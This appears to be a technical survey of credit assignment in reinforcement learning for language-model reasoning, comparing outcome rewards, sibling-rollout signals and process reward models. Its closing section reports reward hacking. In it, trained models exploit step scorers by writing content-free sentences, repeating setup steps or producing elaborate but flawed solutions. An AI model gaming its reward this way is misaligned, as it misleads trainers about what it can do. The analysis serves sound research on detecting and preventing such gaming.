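Li and colleagues designed this method to fix a weakness in an earlier one, OPSD, which shows the teacher only the correct answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a number of at most three digits, so it can supply no more than about 6.9 nats (10 bits) of information over the entire solution, however capable the teacher is. In practice, it barely changed the teacher's predictions until the final lines. A complete solution contains far more information about the intermediate steps.

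On 512 failed rollouts, the signal was close to zero while the failed and successful rollouts agreed. It jumped at the first token where they differed, then faded over the next 15 to 20 tokens. The jump was about 0.8 to 1.05 nats, depending on the difficulty of the problem, which means the teacher gave the failed token less than half the probability that the student did. In one example, the failed rollout makes a multiplication error at token 312, where the teacher gives the correct number a probability of 0.83 and the student gives it 0.04.

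About 55% of the credit fell within eight tokens of the divergence point, compared with 19% when the teacher saw only the answer. The difference between the two teachers is clear, but these are probably shares of the credit in a stretch of text around the divergence point, not in the whole rollout. Li and colleagues describe the answer-only credit as spread evenly. If the 17 tokens centered on the divergence point hold 19% of it, the credit covers only about 90 tokens in total.

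The method beat GRPO on every benchmark for both models:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 billion parameters | 78.4 | 24.5 | 21.6 | 32.0 | 80.5 |
| Teacher sees the answer | 80.9 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 | 81.4 |
| Teacher sees a successful rollout | 83.6 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 81.9 |
| GRPO, 32 billion parameters | 85.2 | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 86.3 |
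| Teacher sees the answer | 87.0 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 43.0 | 86.9 |
| Teacher sees a successful rollout | 89.4 | 46.0 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 87.3 |

The answer-only teacher, whose signal has no jump at the divergence point, produced a third to a half of most gains over GRPO. The rest appeared only with the successful rollout.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, a training step took 24.1 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO and 20.6 for the answer-only teacher. Generating the rollouts took the same time in all three, so the difference came from the update. The table compares the methods after 1,500 steps each, so GRPO used less than half the training time of the slowest method.

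The method also depends on having both kinds of rollout in the group. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the share that fail and have a successful companion is

$$f = (1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)$$

With eight rollouts, this peaks at 65% when $p$ is about 0.25. At $p = 0.02$ it falls to 13%, and for most failures on such hard problems the teacher has only the answer to work from.

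Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, analyse this family of methods and call token-by-token objectives myopic because they train the student to match the teacher's next token without regard to how well the student would continue afterwards. They show that this often works better than matching whole sequences, which can favour poor early tokens merely because the student and teacher make similar predictions for the tokens that follow. But a myopic objective doesn't measure whether the teacher's token improves the chance of success. In hindsight self-distillation, that depends entirely on the information the teacher has taken from the successful rollout.

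### Does the signal find the error?

Li and colleagues describe the divergence point as the place where the failing rollout "actually goes wrong". Their example, in which the rollouts diverge at token 312, fits this description but isn't typical. Half of the pairs in their AIME measurement had diverged by about token 58, when solutions often still consist of restating the problem or choosing notation.

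Random sampling can explain such a short overlap, even without an error. If two rollouts had a constant 1.2% chance of diverging at each token, half of the pairs would diverge by token 58, and only about 2% would still match at token 311. The true rate surely varies along a solution, but the calculation shows how unlikely two independent rollouts are to remain identical until a late mistake.

A jump in the signal doesn't prove that the failed rollout went wrong there, because a language model given a text and then its opening again tends to predict the word that came next in that text. If the two rollouts first differ at "want" and "need", as in the addition example, the signal will jump there even though the choice is harmless. The successful rollout could also diverge from the failed one at a harmless word and avoid the real mistake 300 tokens later, where the teacher no longer has matching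 text to copy.

Fresh rollouts would show whether the first difference between a failed and a successful rollout is a pivotal step or only a choice of wording. For each pair, the trainer would add each rollout's next token to a separate copy of the shared prefix and have the model continue several times from each. The success rates must exclude the original two rollouts, because they were chosen for their outcomes. If the difference is only wording, the two rates will be equal on average.

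This measurement takes a manageable amount of compute because it doesn't need a precise estimate of the gap for any single pair. With eight continuations from each token, the gap for one pair has a standard error of up to 0.25. Averaging over 512 pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.01 and takes 8,192 completions in total. A judge could also mark the first error in each failed rollout, which would show how many of these errors lie within eight tokens of the divergence point.

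Another check requires no new rollouts. The training loss also covers successful rollouts, each paired with another successful rollout. These pairs also diverge, but neither rollout makes a mistake there that leads to a wrong answer. If the signal jumps as high for them as it does for failed rollouts, most of the jump reflects copying.

The gains over GRPO would stand in either case, but their explanation would change. A model can learn a lot from imitating its own successful solutions without learning which step of a failed one was wrong. Li and colleagues tested one alternative, giving the teacher reference solutions from the training data, which usually shared no opening text with the failed rollout. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 3 to 5 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter model. But reference solutions also differ from the model's own in style and method, so the test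 doesn't isolate the effect of the shared prefix.

A trainer who wants the signal to target the error could combine the method with deliberate branching, starting both the failed and successful rollouts from a prefix that ends just before the suspected mistake. The rollouts then can't diverge any earlier, so the teacher will have matching text up to that step.

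## Checking the signal against process supervision

Comparing sibling continuations requires only a verifier, while process supervision requires a judgement of every step. A trainer who picks the comparison to save that effort will want to know whether the two signals are comparable, which can mean four different things:

- Final accuracy: a model trained on either signal solves as many problems, or a scorer built from either picks right answers as often.
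- Sample efficiency: both signals reach a given accuracy from the same number of solutions.
- Error finding: both locate the first error in a solution equally well.
- Sound reasoning: among solutions with right answers, equally few contain a wrong step.

A model's final accuracy may rise while its reasoning gets worse, for example if it learns to guess a formula from three small cases instead of proving it.

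### What the theory guarantees

Jia and colleagues, who showed that any policy's advantage is a valid step reward, also prove a more general result about sample efficiency. Given a fixed set of finished solutions, learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The proof converts one kind of data into the other:

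1. The trainer looks for a function that gives each step a reward, so that the rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to its known total.
2. The trainer uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and then runs any algorithm that needs them.

If $\hat{r}$ is the fitted function, then for any policy $\pi$ the error in its estimated performance is at most of order

$$\big|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

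Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The number of solutions needed for a given error therefore grows as $H^3$, far slower than exponentially.

The remaining quantity, $C_{sa}$, measures coverage, or how well the data represent what the new policy $\pi$ would do. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ reaches a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data.

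Suppose a game has 20 rounds and two buttons, the state records only the round number, and the data come from a player who presses buttons at random. A policy that always presses left does so twice as often as the random player in every round, so $C_{sa}$ is 2. The same ratio for whole games is $2^{20}$, or about a million, because the random player almost never presses left 20 times in a row. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback depended on the ratio for whole games, but Jia and colleagues prove that $C_{sa}$ is enough.

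Many games pass through the same state, so the data combine each beginning with many endings. Suppose the fitted rewards are 0.2 too high in one beginning and 0.2 too low in one ending. The total is right when the two occur together but wrong when that beginning occurs with other endings. An error can go unnoticed in the fit only if it is nearly the same for every beginning that leads to a given state and the endings from that state offset it. Such errors also cancel when a new policy combines familiar beginnings and endings in a new way.

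Written solutions don't have this property, because the state is the whole prefix. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the last state contains the entire solution. Jia and colleagues point this out when they discuss token-level DPO. State-action coverage then becomes coverage of whole solutions, which their theorem was meant to avoid.

This matters more when the data are further from the policy the trainer wants. If the model that wrote the data gives each step of the desired solution a probability of 0.9, the ratio is about 8 after 20 steps and 38,000 after 100. With a probability of 0.5 per step, it reaches a million after 20. The guarantee is useful for short solutions that the model already comes close to writing, but of little use for long ones.

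The theorem also uses a narrow definition of step feedback, in which the trainer sees the true reward of each step and these rewards add up to the total. When a verifier checks only the final answer, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so this feedback would tell the trainer nothing beyond the outcome. A person who marks a line of algebra as wrong provides different information. The theorem therefore can't show that outcome feedback matches human step labels at finding errors or producing sound reasoning.

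### Where the equivalence breaks down

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when only outcomes are available. They study fixed datasets in which each step can earn up to 1. With only a total reward for each solution, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4 C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ solutions of $H$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^4$. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards, from earlier work, is $H^3$, so they estimate that learning from totals alone takes $H$ times as much data, or 20 times as much for 20 steps. The exact factor in general depends on whether an algorithm using step rewards can achieve the $H^3$ lower bound.

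The number of solutions a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps if a solution earns a reward only when every step succeeds. The button game then works like a combination lock, with one right button in each of 20 rounds and a reward only for the full combination. Random presses open the lock about once in a million games. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ solutions in such a task, even though $C_{sa}$ is at most 2. With $H = 20$, their bound requires at least 262,144 games to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. If the data instead showed whether each press was right, a few games would reveal the combination.

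This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which is about rewards that are sums of per-step rewards. A trainer could make the lock's reward such a sum by having the state record whether every press so far has been right. But random presses are rarely all correct up to the late rounds, so $C_{sa}$ would grow to $2^H$.

Some reasoning problems are like the lock, especially those the model fails every time. Sibling continuations don't help on those problems either, because they all fail too. On a problem the model already solves a quarter of the time, the data contain plenty of successes, so the lower bound is irrelevant.

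*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies online learning, where the learner collects its own data. It proves that an algorithm can learn from outcomes alone with a number of samples proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a measure of how well the best possible dataset could cover the task. The algorithm has to fit the step rewards and the values together, because a learner that fits the rewards first and then explores can get stuck where it never collects the data that would correct its reward estimates.

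The negative result concerns a task with only two steps, in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. Known algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples when given the reward for each step, but any algorithm given only the outcome, the sum of those rewards, needs a number exponential in $d$. Learning from outcomes can therefore be hard even when solutions are short, because a reward structure that makes learning easy with step rewards may not help when only their sum is available.

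Neither result is directly about locating a mistake. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ was faulty. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the solution looks just after a good or a faulty step, and suppose each later step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of that difference. A test with total error $\epsilon$ then needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

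outcomes. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million outcomes can reach back about 110 steps. With $\eta = 0.7$ they reach back 32. More sampling helps slowly, since doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps even at $\eta = 0.9$. Emadi explains that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length.

The bound depends on the evidence of a mistake fading over later steps, and for many mistakes it doesn't. If the model never notices the sign error in the algebra example, the answer is just as wrong after thirty more lines as after three, so $\eta$ is close to 1. The evidence fades when later steps lead to similar results with or without the mistake, and then avoiding the mistake would hardly change the final accuracy. So outcome feedback can be poor at finding an early error without losing much accuracy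 because of it.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers a learner that judges whether solutions are correct. The argument uses a family of models that have the same overall success rate but differ in which step is unusually error-prone. Guo states that outcome labels require $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels for solutions with $n$ steps, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. However, this ratio doesn't follow from the two error bounds that Guo combines to get it. With $T$ examples, the bound for outcome labels is proportional to $n \ln T / T$ and the bound for step labels to $n \ln(T/n)/T$, and these are nearly equal for large $T$. Guo also calls the absolute bounds vacuous at realistic dataset sizes. The ratio measured on MATH, 4.8, is better evidence that step labels save data, at least for training a verifier.

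### Early experiments with human step labels

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) provides the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using GSM8K. Models trained only on final-answer feedback made about as many final-answer errors as models trained on step-level feedback, and needed fewer labels. Getting sound reasoning steps, however, required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them.

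The study's best results lowered the final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The starting figures are the best earlier results, so the whole improvement can't be credited to step labels. But the study shows why final accuracy is a poor measure of sound reasoning, since two models with similar final-answer error rates can differ several-fold in how often their correct answers rest on bad steps.

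Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear difference in final accuracy too, on the harder MATH problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first error in each. A PRM trained on these labels then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for picking the most common answer.

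Those two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, which makes the 5.8-point gap hard to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best PRM supplied both step and outcome labels for the same solutions. Step labels still worked better. This is good evidence that step labels help a scorer pick solutions, but they didn't use the scores to train the model that writes the solutions. Their step labels also came originally from people, while comparing sibling continuations gives only success rates.

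### Step scores from response-level labels

A trainer can also get step scores without labelling steps or sampling new continuations. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a model only to tell good finished responses from bad ones. They define its reward for a response as the log-ratio that DPO uses, $r(y) = \beta \log\big[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. Because a model's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the same ratio is available for any partial response, and it satisfies

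$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big]$$

The right-hand side averages over the ways the reference model might finish the response. The score of a prefix is therefore a kind of value, and the change in score across a step is that step's reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

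In the algebra example, suppose training has made every successful solution 1.8 times as likely as before and every failed one 0.2 times as likely. After step 2, the average ratio is $0.60 \times 1.8 + 0.40 \times 0.2 = 1.16$. It rises to 1.56 after the correct expansion and falls to 0.36 after the sign error. Each step's reward is $\beta$ times the change in the logarithm of this average, which gives $+0.30\beta$ for the correct expansion and $-1.17\beta$ for the sign error.

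These rewards have the same signs as the advantages, which are +0.25 and −0.50. An implicit PRM therefore estimates roughly what a branch comparison measures. Like that comparison, it can score a successful guess above a proof.

Implicit PRMs did better at choosing among finished solutions than a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*-style rollout labels, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels didn't improve them further. But those labels also came from counting which prefixes lead to right answers, so they mostly repeated information that the implicit PRM already had. The test also counted only final answers. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that step supervision is unnecessary.

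*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses the idea in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, keeps updating the implicit PRM on the model's own rollouts and the verifier's results, and combines the PRM's step rewards with the outcome reward. PRIME needed only about 40% as many training steps as a run with outcome rewards alone to reach the same training reward, and this gain in sample efficiency required no extra labels.

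Step data did help with finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating the first wrong step. The PRM released with PRIME scored 34.5 when trained on outcomes alone and 46.6 after a second stage that added labels from a stronger model. This may be because a judge that reads the steps supplies information that success rates don't contain.

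Fan and colleagues also trained several scorers from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, and had each choose the best of eight solutions:

| Scorer | Labels for training | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | n/a | 67.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| SCAN | Steps, from rollouts | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Untrained judge | None | 60.3 | 72.8 |
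| Same judge after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 | 73.3 |

The implicit PRM and SCAN differ by 0.4 points at choosing answers but by 20 points at finding errors. Training the judge improved its error finding by 25 points but its answer choices by only half a point. A trainer who tested the two PRMs only on choosing final answers would conclude that they were interchangeable.

The last row comes from Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS. The judge, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering, marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid, then marks the final answer as right or wrong. Only the verdict on the final answer affects its reward. Checking the steps helps the judge get that verdict right, so training on the verdict also improves the checking.

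The written reasoning is essential. For the standard version of Qwen3-4B, the ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving labels and by 0.7 when it gave the labels directly. Outcome labels can therefore train an excellent error finder, but it finds errors by reading the steps, which a statistical comparison of where continuations end up doesn't do.

Fan and colleagues support the method with a proof that the judge's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are valid. But the proof guarantees at most one bit of information, the most that a verdict of right or wrong can carry. Naming the first error among ten steps, or saying that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The reasoning could therefore satisfy the bound by indicating that there is an error without indicating where.

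Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned this way. As it trained, its verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and fell. Transfer was also weaker on AgentProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first bad action of an agent that uses tools. The standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B improved by 2.5 and 5.4 points on it. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

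### Scoring prefixes by usefulness

A direct test of usefulness against correctness would train two scorers on the same data and change only which of the two each scorer measures. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) comes closest. It defines the gain of a prefix as how much a solver's success rate rises when the solver starts from that prefix instead of from the problem alone. Six small models each write eight continuations from every prefix and eight solutions from scratch. Of two prefixes, the one with the higher average gain, after adjusting for each model's typical range, counts as better. About 280,000 such pairs are used to train a scorer called the Prefix Utility Model (PUM).

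One of the baselines, PQM, learns estimates of value from the same pool of prefixes. Zhou and colleagues present the contrast between them as a test of gain against value. But they compare prefixes only within the same problem, where the success rate from scratch cancels:

$$\big[q(p_1) - q(\varnothing)\big] - \big[q(p_2) - q(\varnothing)\big] = q(p_1) - q(p_2)$$

Here $q(p)$ is a solver's success rate from prefix $p$, and $q(\varnothing)$ is its success rate from the problem alone. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change which member of a pair scores higher, or by how much. PUM's advantage over PQM must therefore come from something else, such as averaging over six solvers or filtering out pairs on which they disagree.

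The third scorer in the reinforcement learning test, labelled PRM below, learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels on different solutions, so its results reflect both the data and the target. Those labels come from rollouts, so even this test doesn't compare usefulness with human judgements of correctness.

Zhou and colleagues used each scorer to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without the usual reward for the final answer. For PUM, the reward of a segment is the change in score from its beginning to its end. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems:

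| Step scores from | With final-answer reward | Step scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 55.2 | n/a |
| PRM | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| PQM | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| PUM | 58.1 | 57.2 |

The gain over plain GRPO is encouraging but modest, at 26 more problems solved out of 902. Training on PUM's scores alone kept working, which is the stronger result. With the other two scorers, accuracy rose and then collapsed as the model learned to write longer solutions that scored well.

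Search puts similar pressure on a scorer, because more candidates give it more chances to rank a bad one highly. As the number of candidates in a Llama model's search for MATH500 solutions grew from 4 to 100, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 23.0% with the PRM but rose from 57.4% to 73.6% with PUM.

PUM also improved sample efficiency on problems where, in theory, outcomes provide the least signal. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, so GRPO got almost no signal from them. After 20 updates, training on PUM's scores alone was about 21 points ahead of GRPO, which needed about 5.4 times as many updates to catch up. The scores could help on these problems because they came from a model trained on other problems, where some continuations had succeeded. A trainer who relied on fresh sibling comparisons would not have this information.

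All of these tests measure final accuracy. They show that a signal based on success rates can match or beat a conventional PRM on that measure, but they don't show whether PUM can find the first error in a response or whether the trained model reasons more soundly.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses step correctness alone to divide the credit within a failed solution. Its method, VPPO, uses a PRM to find the first error. Tokens before the error get a reward of $\alpha = 0.5$, tokens from the error onwards get 0, and every token of a successful solution gets 1. The trainer then averages each solution's rewards over its tokens and subtracts the group's mean of those averages.

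In the algebra example, suppose each failed solution has ten steps of equal length and makes the sign error at step 3. A failed solution's average reward is then 0.1. With eight rollouts, the tokens get these advantages:

| Tokens | GRPO without scaling, four succeed | VPPO, four succeed | VPPO, all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful solution | +0.50 | +0.45 | n/a |
| Steps 1 and 2 of a failed solution | −0.50 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
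| Step 3 onwards | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.10 |

When half the rollouts succeed, VPPO mostly avoids penalizing good steps. When all of them fail, it still provides a signal, while GRPO and comparisons among siblings do not. Liu and colleagues prove that on a tree of possible solutions with few correct paths, learning from outcome rewards takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while learning from their rewards takes about $H$. The problem is like the earlier combination lock, but with a PRM that indicates how many digits are right.

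VPPO gives steps credit for being correct even when they are unhelpful. In the example with the thirty numbers, the plan to add them one at a time comes before the first arithmetic mistake. If every rollout follows that plan and fails, VPPO makes the plan more likely, even though the plan caused most of the drop in the chance of success. A branch comparison at that point would penalize the plan.

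Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 failed rollouts. The correct part averaged 34% of the steps. They also continued from such correct prefixes on AIME 2025. For 8 of the 30 problems, 32 full attempts had all failed, but at least one of the prefixes led to a right answer within 32 continuations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each amount to 1,024 further attempts. A model with a constant success rate of 0.3% would fail all of the first 32 attempts 91% of the time and succeed at least once in the next 1,024 about 95% of the time.

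The training results are more informative. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| PRM scores averaged into the final reward | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of correct steps added to the final reward | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

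VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points and added only about 10% to the time per update. The most useful comparison is with the method in the third row, which also starts from the position of the first error but turns it into one number for the whole solution. That method did worse than GRPO on the two base models, so where the trainer applies the information seems to matter as much as having it.

Rewarding the whole correct prefix taught the model to split its work into many small steps so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the last part of the prefix unrewarded.

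Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compared their methods with training on sibling continuations, so a trainer who wants to know how a particular branch signal compares with theirs has to test it.

### A test for a branch signal

The test starts with solutions written by the model in training. People, or a strong judge whose work people have spot-checked, mark the first error in each. Some solutions should reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because otherwise the test can't distinguish useful steps from correct ones. The trainer then computes the branch signal for every step up to the first marked error and treats the first step that scores below a threshold as the predicted error. The trainer should choose the threshold using a separate set of solutions.

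Each meaning of "comparable" needs its own measure, with a process-supervised baseline that starts from the same model:

| Meaning | What to report |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Accuracy on new problems after training with equal total compute, including rollouts and judging |
| Sample efficiency | Solutions, labels and compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy |
| Error finding | Share of first errors located exactly, and share of flawless solutions wrongly flagged |
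| Sound reasoning | Share of right-answer solutions from the trained model that contain a wrong step |

The two figures for error finding should appear separately, since a signal can find many errors by flagging almost every step. Judges who assess whether the reasoning is sound shouldn't know which training method produced a solution. About 100 solutions with correct final answers from each model are enough to distinguish a 14% reasoning error rate from a 3.4% rate, but distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 from each.

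A good score on error finding can still mislead, because most wrong steps also lower the chance of success. A signal that knows nothing about correctness will find those errors anyway. The informative steps are the ones where the two disagree:

| Step | Correct? | Advantage | A correctness signal | A usefulness signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding the bracket correctly | Yes | +0.25 | High | High |
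| Sign error | No | −0.50 | Low | Low |
| Adding thirty numbers one at a time | Yes | −0.68 | High | Low |
| Guessing a formula instead of proving it | No | +0.15 | Low | High |

The last advantage assumes that the model guesses half the time, with success rates of 70% after the guess and 40% after the proof.

To find such steps in real solutions, the trainer estimates the advantage of each labelled step using rollouts separate from those that produced the signal. The trainer then groups correct and wrong steps with similar advantages and measures how often the signal scores the correct one higher. A signal that tracks correctness will still score the correct step higher well over half the time. If the rate falls to about 50% while the signal still rises and falls with advantage among correct steps, the signal is tracking usefulness. With 200 steps of each kind, the standard error of this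 rate is about 3 percentage points.

Noise in the rollouts can distort the result. Wrong steps usually have lower advantages, so a wrong step that appears harmless is more likely than a correct one to have benefited from lucky sampling. Even a signal that measures only usefulness would then score correct steps higher slightly more than half the time. The trainer can measure this effect by estimating the advantages again from a second batch of rollouts and running the same test on those estimates. The new estimates reflect correctness only through its effect on success, so the branch signal has to outperform these estimates to show that it can be used to identify wrong steps.

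## Checking whether localized rewards reduce reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high measured reward without doing what the trainer wanted to measure. For example, a model might exploit a bug in the answer checker, or guess a formula from three small cases when the trainer wanted a proof.

When a trainer rewards individual steps, the model can exploit a learned step scorer, such as a PRM, or the verifier that checks the finished solution. Comparing sibling continuations by how often they succeed removes the need for a learned scorer, but the model can still exploit the verifier.

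### Exploiting a learned step scorer

A PRM can give a high score to a step that makes no sense. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, show a PRM giving 0.973 to a step that required $x$ to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The search that the PRM was guiding ended in a wrong answer. They blame features such as stock phrases and step length, which tended to appear in steps with high labels in the PRM's training data.

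Training on such scores makes the problem worse, because the model keeps whatever raises them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's score as the reward. They did this with two PRMs:

| PRM | Score for a whole solution | Score after training | Accuracy | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
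| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Chance of success after the last step | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest step score | 1.0 | 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. Accuracy was near zero throughout the Skywork run, so the run shows that the score can rise without better answers, but not that training made a capable model worse. With the Qwen PRM, the model learned to write sentences with no mathematics in them, which contain no mistakes to penalize.

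Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They had another model reword the trained model's solutions while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy hardly changed, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

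Before any training, rewording ordinary solutions had changed the PRMs' scores very little, but the PRMs were much less reliable at detecting damaged logic. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Attaching a solution to a different problem lowered Qwen's average score by just 0.32 and Skywork's by 0.20, and both often missed the mismatch. The study describes Skywork as better at detecting it, but Qwen's average drop was larger, so the ranking is unclear.

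*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) described an older exploit, in which a model could get a very high total reward from a PRM by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies, called Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so extra steps can't increase the total without limit. Advantages prevent this exploit in the same way.

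Reward hacking still occurs when individual steps are rewarded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps that they know earn partial credit, and it subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a solution goes in circles without reaching the answer. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward from two kinds of step scorer climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A third scorer, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, avoided this. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs have a clearer advantage in choosing among solutions than in reinforcement learning, where rewards for final answers can work better.

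### Adding step scores or taking the minimum

How the trainer combines the step scores also affects how easy they are to exploit. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main cause of hacking with PRMs, and proposes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead.

Suppose a PRM gives each step a score between −1 and 1. The table compares three invented responses to the algebra problem:

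| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Solution with the sign error | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| The setup written ten times, with no answer | 0.9 each time | 9.0 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, repeating the setup scores almost three times as high as solving the problem, and every further repetition adds 0.9. Taking the minimum instead removes the gain from repetition, but the empty response still scores higher than the correct one (0.9 versus 0.7) because it contains no low-scoring step. The model exploited this same weakness in the Qwen PRM, which also used the lowest step score.

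The two rules also assign credit differently within a solution. Let $r_i$ be the score of step $i$, $n$ the number of steps, and $w$ the step with the lowest score. With the sum, step $t$ gets credit for its own score and all later ones. With the minimum, its credit is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

For the solution with the sign error, this gives:

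| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, setup | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2, setup | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 3, sign error | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4, remaining algebra | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum rewards the opening and penalizes the attempt to solve the problem, so the model can increase its reward by writing a good opening and never attempting a solution. Cheng and colleagues saw a model learn to do this in training, writing preliminary thoughts and then stopping. The minimum avoids this problem by giving up some localization. It penalizes the two correct steps as much as the error, similar to plain GRPO. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted sum that gives low scores most of the weight.

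In training, the sum failed almost at once. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that had learned from human step labels. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC 2023 |
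|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Verified answers on every problem | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PRM with the minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| PRM with the minimum, and verified answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Nearly all of the large apparent gain from adding a few verified answers comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, of which the combined method solved 33 and the other two solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods are within a point of each other. But the combined method also did best with two other models, by two to three points, so adding verified answers probably has some benefit.

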